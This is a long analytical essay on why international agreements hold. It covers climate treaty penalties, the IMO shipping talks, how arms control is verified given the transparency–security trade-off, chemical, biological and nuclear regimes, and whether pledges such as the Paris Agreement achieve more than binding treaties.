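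Kyoto's negotiators did agree on a penalty in 2001. A country that exceeded its emissions limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus a further 30% of it. But the penalty depended on the offender's cooperation, because the extra cuts would count against a limit for the next period that the country itself had to accept. It could demand a limit high enough to absorb the penalty, refuse to take part, or join, miss the target again and carry the penalty forward indefinitely.

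The penalty was not legally binding either. Article 18 of the protocol required states to adopt any compliance mechanism "entailing binding consequences" as an amendment. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so any country that expected to miss its target could decline to ratify.

Other countries could impose one part of the penalty by suspending an offender's right to trade emission allowances. But this would have hurt countries that had complied. Suspending a large seller would have raised the price of allowances, leading buyers to object, and suspending a large buyer would have lowered the price, leading sellers to object.

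Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled them illegal. The European Union (EU), which then had the right to retaliate, drew up a list of politically sensitive American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start. The EU could aim its retaliation at the United States alone, and its own steelmakers wanted the American tariffs gone. A country cannot retaliate against another in the same way by withholding a stable climate from it.

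Kyoto's penalty did little to hold Canada to its target. The target was 6% below Canada's 1990 emissions, and by 2006 its emissions were 28% above that level. The government stopped trying to meet the target and said the world was "turning the page on Kyoto". In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving the protocol, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, before any penalty could apply. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but took no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set the second-period targets came into force on the last day of that period.

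### Tariffs and climate clubs

A natural response is to give a climate treaty the trade measures that Kyoto lacked. These are of two kinds, with different purposes. The first, a border adjustment, charges importers for the emissions released in making a product, so that foreign producers gain no advantage from weaker rules in their own countries. The European Union has applied one to steel, cement and a few other goods since January 2026. A border adjustment reduces leakage, but a country willing to accept the charge on its exports can still free-ride. The second is a penalty for staying out of the treaty, which does not have to be precisely targeted because its aim is to make countries join.

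Carbon is a poor fit for either. Making almost anything releases some carbon dioxide, so a border adjustment that covered everything would require an emissions estimate for every traded product. Two identical products from the same country may have very different emissions, depending on where each factory gets its electricity. The same problem led Montreal's parties to drop the ban on goods made with CFCs. Montreal could do without that ban, but nearly all carbon emissions come from how goods are made. A charge on traded goods also affects only part of an economy, and a country is unlikely to clean up its power stations, homes and cars to spare a small export industry from it.

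In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus avoids the measurement problem by proposing a uniform tariff. A group of countries would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. He tested the idea in a model with 15 world regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the only groups that held together did little more than their members would have done separately. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. With a price of $100, even a 10% tariff could not secure full membership. Small penalties can thus support a moderately demanding agreement, but more demanding agreements need larger penalties.

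Barrett had set out the main objections to blunt trade penalties seven years earlier. Heavier penalties are less credible, because tariffs also raise costs for the countries that impose them. It is also unclear who could legitimately decide what each country ought to do and how severely to punish one that refuses. Countries that think the decision unfair may retaliate, which could lead to a trade war and no climate agreement. Nordhaus's answer was to amend international trade law to allow the club's tariff and forbid retaliation, but this requires the consent of countries that the tariff is meant to coerce. The G7 countries set up a body called the Climate Club in December 2022, but it has neither a common carbon price nor a tariff on outsiders.

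Some political scientists doubt that free-riding is the main obstacle. Jessica Green of the University of Toronto told Inside Climate News that the larger problem is the hold of fossil fuel companies over domestic politics. If she is right, a tariff will change a government's position only when the exporters it hurts have more political influence than the fossil fuel companies.

Barrett proposes dividing the climate problem into parts and writing a separate treaty for each gas or industry that suits trade measures. One candidate is aluminium, because 12 countries make 82% of it and the industry uses only two smelting technologies. Members could agree on a standard for smelters and buy aluminium only from countries that meet it. He also thinks it sensible that the Kyoto Protocol left shipping to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates ships,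 because ships sail worldwide and need the same standards everywhere.

### The shipping talks

The IMO has since tried to write such a rule. International shipping runs almost entirely on oil and produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the IMO's members approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. From 2028 to 2035, ships would have had to meet two increasingly strict limits on emissions per unit of fuel energy. A ship that missed a limit would have had to buy "remedial units", at a higher price if it missed both. The money would have gone into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

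The framework included both the payments and the trade measure that Barrett prescribes. The payments would have come from its fund. The trade measure came from the pollution convention that the framework would have amended, which requires members to apply their rules to visiting ships even if the ships' home countries have not accepted those rules. A country that rejected the framework therefore could not have exempted its ships from the charge when they called at members' ports.

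The United States left the talks that April and warned of "reciprocal measures" if they succeeded, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. Its threats became more specific as the final vote approached in October. Shakil and Baer reported for Reuters that the United States was considering closing its ports to ships from countries that supported the framework, restricting visas and imposing sanctions on officials. A State Department spokesperson quoted in gCaptain's *Shipping emissions* also mentioned tariffs and port levies. The United States was threatening countries that were about to adopt a binding rule, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol had threatened countries that stayed out of one.

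At the October meeting, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. According to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, after intense lobbying in which some governments changed their positions. The timing suggests that the threats mattered, but the two votes don't measure how much. Voting to postpone a decision is easier than voting against it, and oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose a charge on oil.

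To add such threats to the ten-state example, suppose that nine states are in the treaty and the tenth punishes each of them for belonging. Before the punishment, each member gets 9 − 3.5 − 1 = 4.5 and would get zero if it left, so any punishment above 4.5 breaks up the treaty. Whether the treaty survives depends on which side controls access to the more valuable markets. The United States and the European Community were both inside the ozone treaty, but on shipping the world's largest importer was on the other side.

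Support did not recover much in the following year. Nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework at a meeting that ended on 1 May 2026. DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* counted 55 in favour and 51 that wanted to reopen or substantially weaken it. That count makes it hard to accept the claim in World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that a handful of countries thwarted the rest. An observer from a German conservation group, quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*, listed the United States, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Panama and Liberia among the opponents at the next meeting. Panama and Liberia run two of the world's largest ship registries, so a ban on their ships in American ports would be especially costly to them.

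Much of the industry wanted a deal, but its support was not enough to secure one. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that 107 shipping organisations had urged governments to agree on a workable global rule. The EU and Britain already have similar rules, and shipowners would prefer a single system that also covers their competitors, much as DuPont did with CFCs.

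The IMO again put off adopting the framework at its meeting in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Governments chose to base further talks on a compromise text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes this text as weaker in several ways. The two limits would become one, to be split in two at an unspecified later date, and the numbers are again up for negotiation. Shipping companies that miss their targets could invest in green shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on the investment. The change may attract some of the opponents, but only by requiring less of everyone, as the forest credits did for Kyoto. Tonga has objected that the compromise merely delays the major disputes until the next session. Talks resume in April 2027, the framework could be adopted that October,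 and ships would not have to comply before 2030.

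## The view that treaties bind when compliance can be checked safely

A trade ban or a fine is useful only if the other parties can tell who broke the rule. This is especially hard with weapons, because governments hide them. In principle, a government could always prove that it was complying by letting foreigners look wherever they liked, but few governments will do this. According to the third account of why agreements bind, governments refuse because verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on compliance, can also reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty.

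### How much checking is enough, and how much is too much

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats unseen and loses L if the others catch it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings it (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. The state does at least as well by complying when this is zero or less, which means when p is at least G/(G + L).

| Gain from unseen cheating (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
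|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 30% |
| 30 | 7 | 81% |
| 30 | 70 | 30% |

If the temptation to cheat rises tenfold, the required chance of detection rises from 30% to about 81%. Making the penalty ten times larger would bring it back down, but penalties that large are hard to make credible, as the climate treaties show.

Inspections can also expose military secrets. Suppose satellites and spies have a 40% chance of detecting cheating without the inspected state's help. When G is 3 and L is 7, the treaty needs no inspectors. When G is 30, inspectors have to add another 41 percentage points. Suppose also that the treaty is worth 6 to the inspected state. If each added point exposes secrets worth 0.1, the state loses 4.1 and accepts the inspections. If each exposes secrets worth 0.2, it loses 8.2 and refuses, even if it never meant to cheat.

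Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off and build a formal model of it. Two states bargain repeatedly over something they both want. One can spend money trying to develop new weapons, with some chance of success each time. The other can make concessions or take a costly step, such as imposing sanctions, building weapons or going to war. The first state also chooses whether to allow monitoring, which makes secret arming easier to detect but may also give its rival an advantage in a war.

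Without a deal, the first state arms and the second either tolerates this or reacts. A deal saves both states money, and the second can use part of its saving to reward the first for complying. If spies and satellites reveal enough, the two can agree without inspections. Otherwise the first state must be open enough to make its own cheating unattractive, but not so open that the second would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if satisfying the second state requires more openness than is safe for the first.

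One surprising result is that the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying. With good enough monitoring, the rival would learn of any new weapons programme as soon as it began and could respond at least as well as it could without a treaty. Mistrust alone therefore cannot explain why arms control is rare.

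Coe and Vaynman note in an online appendix that, in their model, a state without a deal stays closed to inspectors even though its rival already knows it will arm. The state does so only to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its arming. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of a hidden weapon.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed the inspectors anyway, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

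Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspections to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Almost every visit Iraq blocked involved sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger the inspectors posed to the regime.

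Other scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, settled the matter at modest cost. But the group worked under a military occupation, when Saddam had no regime left to protect. Its success suggests that a thorough enough search was possible, and also why Saddam would never have allowed one. The model assumes that each side knows how much monitoring would harm the other's security, but in this case senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign of guilt.

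The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' large warships and had no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Limits on armies and air forces, by contrast, would have required inspectors of the kind the Allies had sent to defeated Germany, because conscription could turn civilians into soldiers and a factory that made airliners could make bombers.

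France insisted on such inspections, and Britain refused them. Britain's military stocks had run dangerously low, and the minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against German attack, and France might have stopped believing the promise if it had seen how low those stocks were. The United States had a similar worry about Japan and the defences of the Philippines. The powers agreed no limits on land or air forces, while the naval limits held until the mid-1930s.

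The trade-off also shaped arms control in the Cold War. According to a 1951 CIA report, more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In 1980 the two sides began talks on intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have examined stealth technology and radar.

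A second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower scheme. Inspectors would watch one production site, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished the whole class of missiles.

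Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure covers all arming where the trade-off was present, which may be much more than the trade-off caused. They also judge the trade-off's severity largely from what officials said at the time, and officials who disliked a treaty for other reasons could still object that inspectors would see too much.

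### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

Almost every military technology also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology determine how much this hinders arms control. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, based on what the equipment looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted. A treaty needs more checking when the uses are harder to tell apart. The second, which they call integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology can do more harm, because inspectors will also learn about much that is unrelated to the treaty.

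| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: civilian rockets no longer complicate limits | Warships, aircraft and artillery: states rely on spying or restrict what inspectors see |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

They classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Sixteen were easy to tell apart and in wide use, while five were in wide use but hard to tell apart. They call this second combination the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. The only agreement in their data from the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count in favour of their theory because it has no working system of verification. They could explain away any unverified treaty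 the same way, which somewhat weakens this argument. The theory explains which limits states can check better than it explains which treaties they sign.

The two articles disagree about one case, although Jane Vaynman co-wrote both. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, but in 1972 they agreed to limit them without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites, which made them hard to tell apart. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, so analysts could distinguish them. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better imaging may achieve little until a weapon looks different from its civilian counterpart.

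### Chemical and biological weapons

The conventions on chemical and biological weapons allow a closer comparison. Each is legally binding, bans an entire class of weapons, and concerns substances and equipment that civilian industry also needs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. They must declare their weapons stocks and the civilian plants that make or use listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the declared sites. They also watched states destroy their declared stockpiles, which the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. A party that suspects another can request a "challenge inspection", though no party ever has. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that such an inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice and that the suspected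 state cannot refuse it. The rules for challenge inspections let the host cover equipment and documents unrelated to the suspicion.

This last provision reflects that the secrets at risk were mainly commercial. Chemical weapons had a narrow role in most armed forces, but chemicals are used throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe report that the industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. American chemical companies then campaigned for the treaty, partly because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-parties. Their trade association warned that staying out could cost them about $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The treaty's success cannot be credited to verification alone, because the trade restrictions and the weapons' modest military value also favoured it.

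The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its weapons programme under cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when scientists who had worked in it defected, the first in 1989. Russia's president admitted to it in 1992.

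States signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though they could not check compliance with it. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, because it thought them of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, so the convention required almost no further change from it. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons and would have had to give them up, but it cheated. The treaty is clear evidence that states will sometimes accept a legal obligation without verification, but much weaker evidence that they will keep one that requires them to give up something they want.

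In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits would miss a determined cheat and would expose its biological defence work and its drug companies' trade secrets. Both objections could be right, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a small quantity is enough for a weapon. A brief visit may therefore reveal a company's methods without revealing what it made last month.

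A working group set up in 2022 is trying again to strengthen the convention. NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the group's August 2026 session in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but remained divided over controls on the transfer of materials and equipment. The group must report on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, before a review conference in 2027, and it had five days of negotiation left after August.

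Inspections do not guarantee compliance either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons and obstructed the inspectors. The other parties suspended some of its rights. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that other states did not then rush to use such weapons. They argue that a breach does the most damage when the other parties fail to respond.

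### Nuclear safeguards

Civilian and military uses are as hard to tell apart by sight in nuclear technology as in biotechnology, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Yet under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept checks on their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because nuclear plants are isolated, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, since the Soviets would then have less reason to attack.

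The system has gaps. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA cannot punish anyone; it reports to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Iran. Iran then accepted a deal in 2015 that opened its reactors and enrichment plants to close monitoring but left out the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman think Iran could not have conceded much more, because visits to the bases might have helped the United States choose targets. Israel and the United States did bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency.

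### Writing rules that are easier to check

Negotiators can sometimes avoid the trade-off by regulating something more visible. Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability, then pump the oily water out before loading again. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil they could discharge at sea. In the 1970s governments added equipment rules, such as requiring many tankers to have separate tanks used only for seawater.

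The political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared the two approaches in *Regime Design Matters* (1994). The same shipowners in the same years obeyed the equipment rules far more often than the discharge limits, even though the equipment was expensive. An oil slick can rarely be traced to the ship that left it, and prosecuting the owner was usually up to the ship's home country. But any port inspector can see that a tank is missing, and the equipment rules let ports detain the ship, which costs an owner more than most fines. To cheat, an owner would also have needed help from a shipbuilder, an insurer and the society that certified the ship. In the formula, G went up, but p came close to 100%.

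A rule of this kind works only if the feature inspectors can see controls the harm. A tanker with separate tanks has much less oily water to dump. If a crew could switch the equipment off at sea, inspectors would have to look for slicks again.

The ozone treaty had a different advantage, because anyone can measure the air. Parties to the Montreal Protocol report their own production and trade, and no international inspectors visit their factories. Production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, should have ended almost everywhere by 2010. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than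 the legal alternatives. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

The air samples exposed no military or commercial secrets, so the trade-off hardly arose. However, scientists needed years to be sure of the rise, and they could locate it only because there were monitoring stations downwind. The case also suggests that even a good substitute does not remove the temptation to cheat. A small factory could still save money on each batch of foam, even though the treaty served China's national interest, and only the Chinese government could punish it.

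### Verified treaties that still end

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had some of the most detailed verification of any agreement in force. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out more than 300 in its first decade. They paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia later refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. As Wasil and colleagues describe, both governments said they would stay within the limits, but neither could check the other on site. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had used in 2021, and it lapsed on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The inspectors' methods and the secrets at stake had changed little since 2011, but relations between the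 two governments had worsened.

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), brings this kind of politics into the theory. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that such agreements become more likely when political change inside a country, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes its rivals less sure what it will do. If a government is 90% sure that its rival would cheat, a treaty looks pointless. If a change of leadership in the rival state lowers that to 50%, a treaty may be worth the risk, provided that it includes intrusive inspections. States on good terms, which had relied on informal understandings, instead hedge against the new uncertainty by writing the terms down, with light monitoring. Her evidence is statistics on the agreements and case studies.

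The INF Treaty is her opening example. In September 1987, with the talks stalled over verification, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's account of the treaty, in which the new sensor made inspections safer and the change of leadership in Moscow altered the Soviet view of which secrets were worth protecting. Egel and Vaynman add that earlier Soviet leaders had feared American attack and had also feared that openness would lead their own citizens to doubt the system.

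Political upheaval is far more common than arms control, so it can at most create an opportunity for arms control. It can also end that opportunity, as when the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, a year after a change of president, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied.

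## The view that pledges can achieve more than binding rules

The Iran deal was itself a pledge. The US State Department told Congress in November 2015 that it was an unsigned set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. Iran still shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. A treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where a majority opposed the deal, so the realistic alternative was no agreement. According to the fourth account of international agreements, this is common, and critics who call pledges weak are comparing them with treaties that governments would never have accepted.

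### What governments promise when the promise is not law

Bodansky's formula, which multiplies ambition, participation and compliance, shows how pledges could achieve more than a binding treaty. Suppose a treaty requires a 10% cut in emissions, covers 40% of the world's emissions and achieves 95% compliance. It lowers world emissions by 3.8% (0.10 × 0.40 × 0.95). If countries with 90% of emissions instead pledge to cut 15% and deliver only 60% of that, world emissions fall by 8.1%. The pledges achieve more than the treaty as long as countries deliver more than about 28% of the cuts they promised.

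The numbers are invented, but real agreements have shown a similar difference in participation. Kyoto's targets came to cover about a quarter of global emissions. Countries that produced more than 80% of emissions, including the United States, China and India, made pledges under the Copenhagen Accord, the political agreement of 2009. Bodansky thinks far fewer would have done so if the pledges had been legally binding. Most of the pledges came within a few months, whereas Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force.

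The effect on ambition is less certain. Bodansky points out that a government may promise more under a treaty, because it is more confident that others will do their part, or less, because it fears being locked in. European governments promised less when bound in 1988, when they met in Sofia to limit nitrogen oxides, a cause of acid rain. In a binding protocol, they agreed only to keep their emissions at or below the 1987 level. Twelve of them also pledged in a separate declaration to cut emissions by about 30% by 1998. Several missed that target, but a country that made half the promised cut still did more than the protocol required.

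The political scientist David Victor, who studied environmental agreements with colleagues in the 1990s, attributes the advantage of pledges to uncertainty. When officials negotiate a limit, they often do not know what it will cost or whether their own farmers and manufacturers will comply. If the limit will be legally binding, they promise only what they are sure they can deliver. A pledge lets them aim higher, find out what is feasible and adjust.

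Anne-Marie Slaughter applied similar reasoning to the Paris Agreement. She called it a statement of good intentions and wrote in Project Syndicate that this was "precisely why it has a good chance of working". She argued that both the problem and the technology would have changed by the time 195 countries had negotiated permanent obligations. Because each country's plan and progress would be public, she expected countries to compete to do better and journalists, campaigners and businesses to press those that fell behind.

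In 1975, the Soviet Union and 34 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which was explicitly not a treaty and included promises to respect human rights. Bodansky considers it one of the most successful human rights instruments. Regular review conferences drew attention to abuses in the Soviet bloc, and dissidents in Moscow and elsewhere formed groups to monitor their own governments. But the pressure took a long time to have much effect. The Soviet authorities jailed many of the monitors, and historians cannot easily separate the influence of Helsinki from the other causes of the Soviet collapse.

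### Help instead of punishment

A pledge cannot carry a legal penalty, but this matters less if states comply with agreements for other reasons. Chayes and Chayes (1993), both former senior US officials, argued in *On Compliance* that they do. They gave three reasons why states keep most of their treaties most of the time. First, a state negotiates a treaty and can refuse to join, so the text usually suits its interests. Second, once it has joined, complying becomes routine for its officials, who do not keep reconsidering whether to comply. Third, officials generally believe that states ought to keep their agreements.

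On this account, most breaches happen for three main reasons other than calculated cheating. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so governments can disagree in good faith about what it requires. Some governments lack the staff, money or control over their own territory to do what they promised. Economies also take time to change, so a country may be in breach for years while moving in the right direction. None of these justifies sanctions, which are costly to impose and which powerful states usually escape. Chayes and Chayes recommend public reporting, ways of settling disputes over meaning, and technical and financial help. They also think a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, not a perfect one.

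The early Montreal Protocol fits the theory well. Many developing countries failed to report their use of CFCs, largely because nobody in the government knew how to collect the figures, and training and money helped more than threats would have. Russia's breach in the 1990s is harder to classify. Barrett credits the hint of trade restrictions with bringing Russia back into compliance, but foreign donors also paid it to close its CFC factories, which it did in 2000. Europe's Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which set national ceilings for four air pollutants, clearly contradicts the theory. Its terms were clear and governments had about a decade to prepare, yet some still exceeded their ceilings, and the countries with more capable administrations did no better than the rest.

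Chayes and Chayes were also writing about treaties, so their argument supports gentle enforcement of binding rules at least as much as leaving rules non-binding. Bodansky lists several ways making a rule legally binding could help even without penalties: ratification commits the legislature as well as the executive, officials build the rule into their routines, and other states judge a breach more harshly.

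### How soft commitments become hard

Defenders of pledges often see them as a first stage. One route to firmer rules starts with a framework treaty, which is legally binding but requires little, and adds limits later in separate treaties called protocols. In March 1985 governments could not agree on how to control CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict aerosols, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to little more than research, exchanging data and taking "appropriate measures", and agreed to keep negotiating. Two months later, scientists reported the ozone hole. Experts from governments and industry compared the costs of different controls at workshops in 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September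 1987.

The framework did not guarantee this outcome. The climate convention of 1992 followed the same plan, but its first protocol, Kyoto, did not produce the same result. A framework can keep the same officials meeting and working from the same data, so that they can act quickly if the science or the cost of action changes, as both did for ozone within two years.

On the other route, governments start with political declarations and later turn them into law. Victor's example is the North Sea. Two conventions from the early 1970s already covered dumping and pollution from land, but the commissions that ran them moved slowly because a reluctant government could hold up a strict rule. From 1984 the environment ministers of the surrounding countries met separately. In London in 1987 they declared that they would cut the phosphorus and nitrogen reaching vulnerable parts of the sea by about half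 between 1985 and 1995, and stop burning waste at sea by the end of 1994. In 1988 a huge algal bloom and the deaths of thousands of seals increased public pressure on the ministers. The commissions then turned much of the declaration into formal decisions. The European Community passed laws on sewage and on nitrates from farms in 1991, and a stronger convention followed in 1992.

The results were mixed. Burning at sea ended in 1991, ahead of schedule. By 1995 most of the countries had roughly halved their phosphorus. It came largely from detergents and sewage, so they could remove it by changing the detergents and improving treatment works. Nitrogen had fallen by only about a quarter, because most of it ran off farmland and governments were unwilling to confront farmers. The nitrates law did not solve this either, and Europe's highest court later ruled against several states, including France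 and Germany, for failing to carry it out properly.

### The record of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets, is the largest test of the idea. It has achieved the participation its supporters hoped for. It entered into force less than a year after its adoption, and nearly every state joined.

Countries have been less reliable about the procedural duties, which are the binding part. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by a deadline at the end of September 2025. National Herald's *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035* (2026) reports that 127 new plans covering 154 parties had come in by the end of August 2026. Most governments eventually filed, but the legal obligation did not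 make them file on time.

What they filed falls well short of the agreement's goals, which are to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the two every year. Its 2026 summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives these figures for the cut in global emissions from 2025 to 2035:

| | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|
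| If countries carry out their new pledges in full | 11–15% |
| Needed for a good chance of staying below 2°C | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it | 45% |

UNEP has concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's projections for 2100 as 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections were 3–3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Projected warming has therefore fallen by 0.2–0.9°C, depending on which figures one compares, partly because of better data and methods.

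*By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in this. Some evidence supports the claim. Global emissions grew by 0.8% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year before that. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than analysts expected in 2015, and UNEP's review of more than 220 climate policies found that many had cut emissions, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). But solar panels were already getting rapidly cheaper before 2015, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories, and China had its own commercial reasons to keep building them. It is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed, because nobody can observe the same decade without it.

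If the agreement's successive rounds of pledges were driving the improvement, projected warming under those pledges should have fallen with each round. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from an independent research group, finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years and that the round of 2035 targets made no meaningful difference. It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. In late 2015 the same group projected about 3.6°C under the policies of the time and 2.7°C under the pledges. Its methods have changed since then, but the comparison suggests that governments have mostly caught up with their first promises and added little to them. The agreement may have encouraged them to catch up, but it has not yet produced the increasingly ambitious pledges that its design depends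 on.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. Lawrence and Wong (2017) recount in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* that negotiators had tried to "Trump proof" the agreement by preventing any party from leaving in the first few years. That delayed the first American exit until November 2020, and President Biden rejoined within months. The second exit took effect only a year after notice. Presidents could both join and leave without a Senate vote. In *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages*, UNEP (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming, and Climate Action Tracker puts the effect of dropping the American targets at 0.06–0.07°C.

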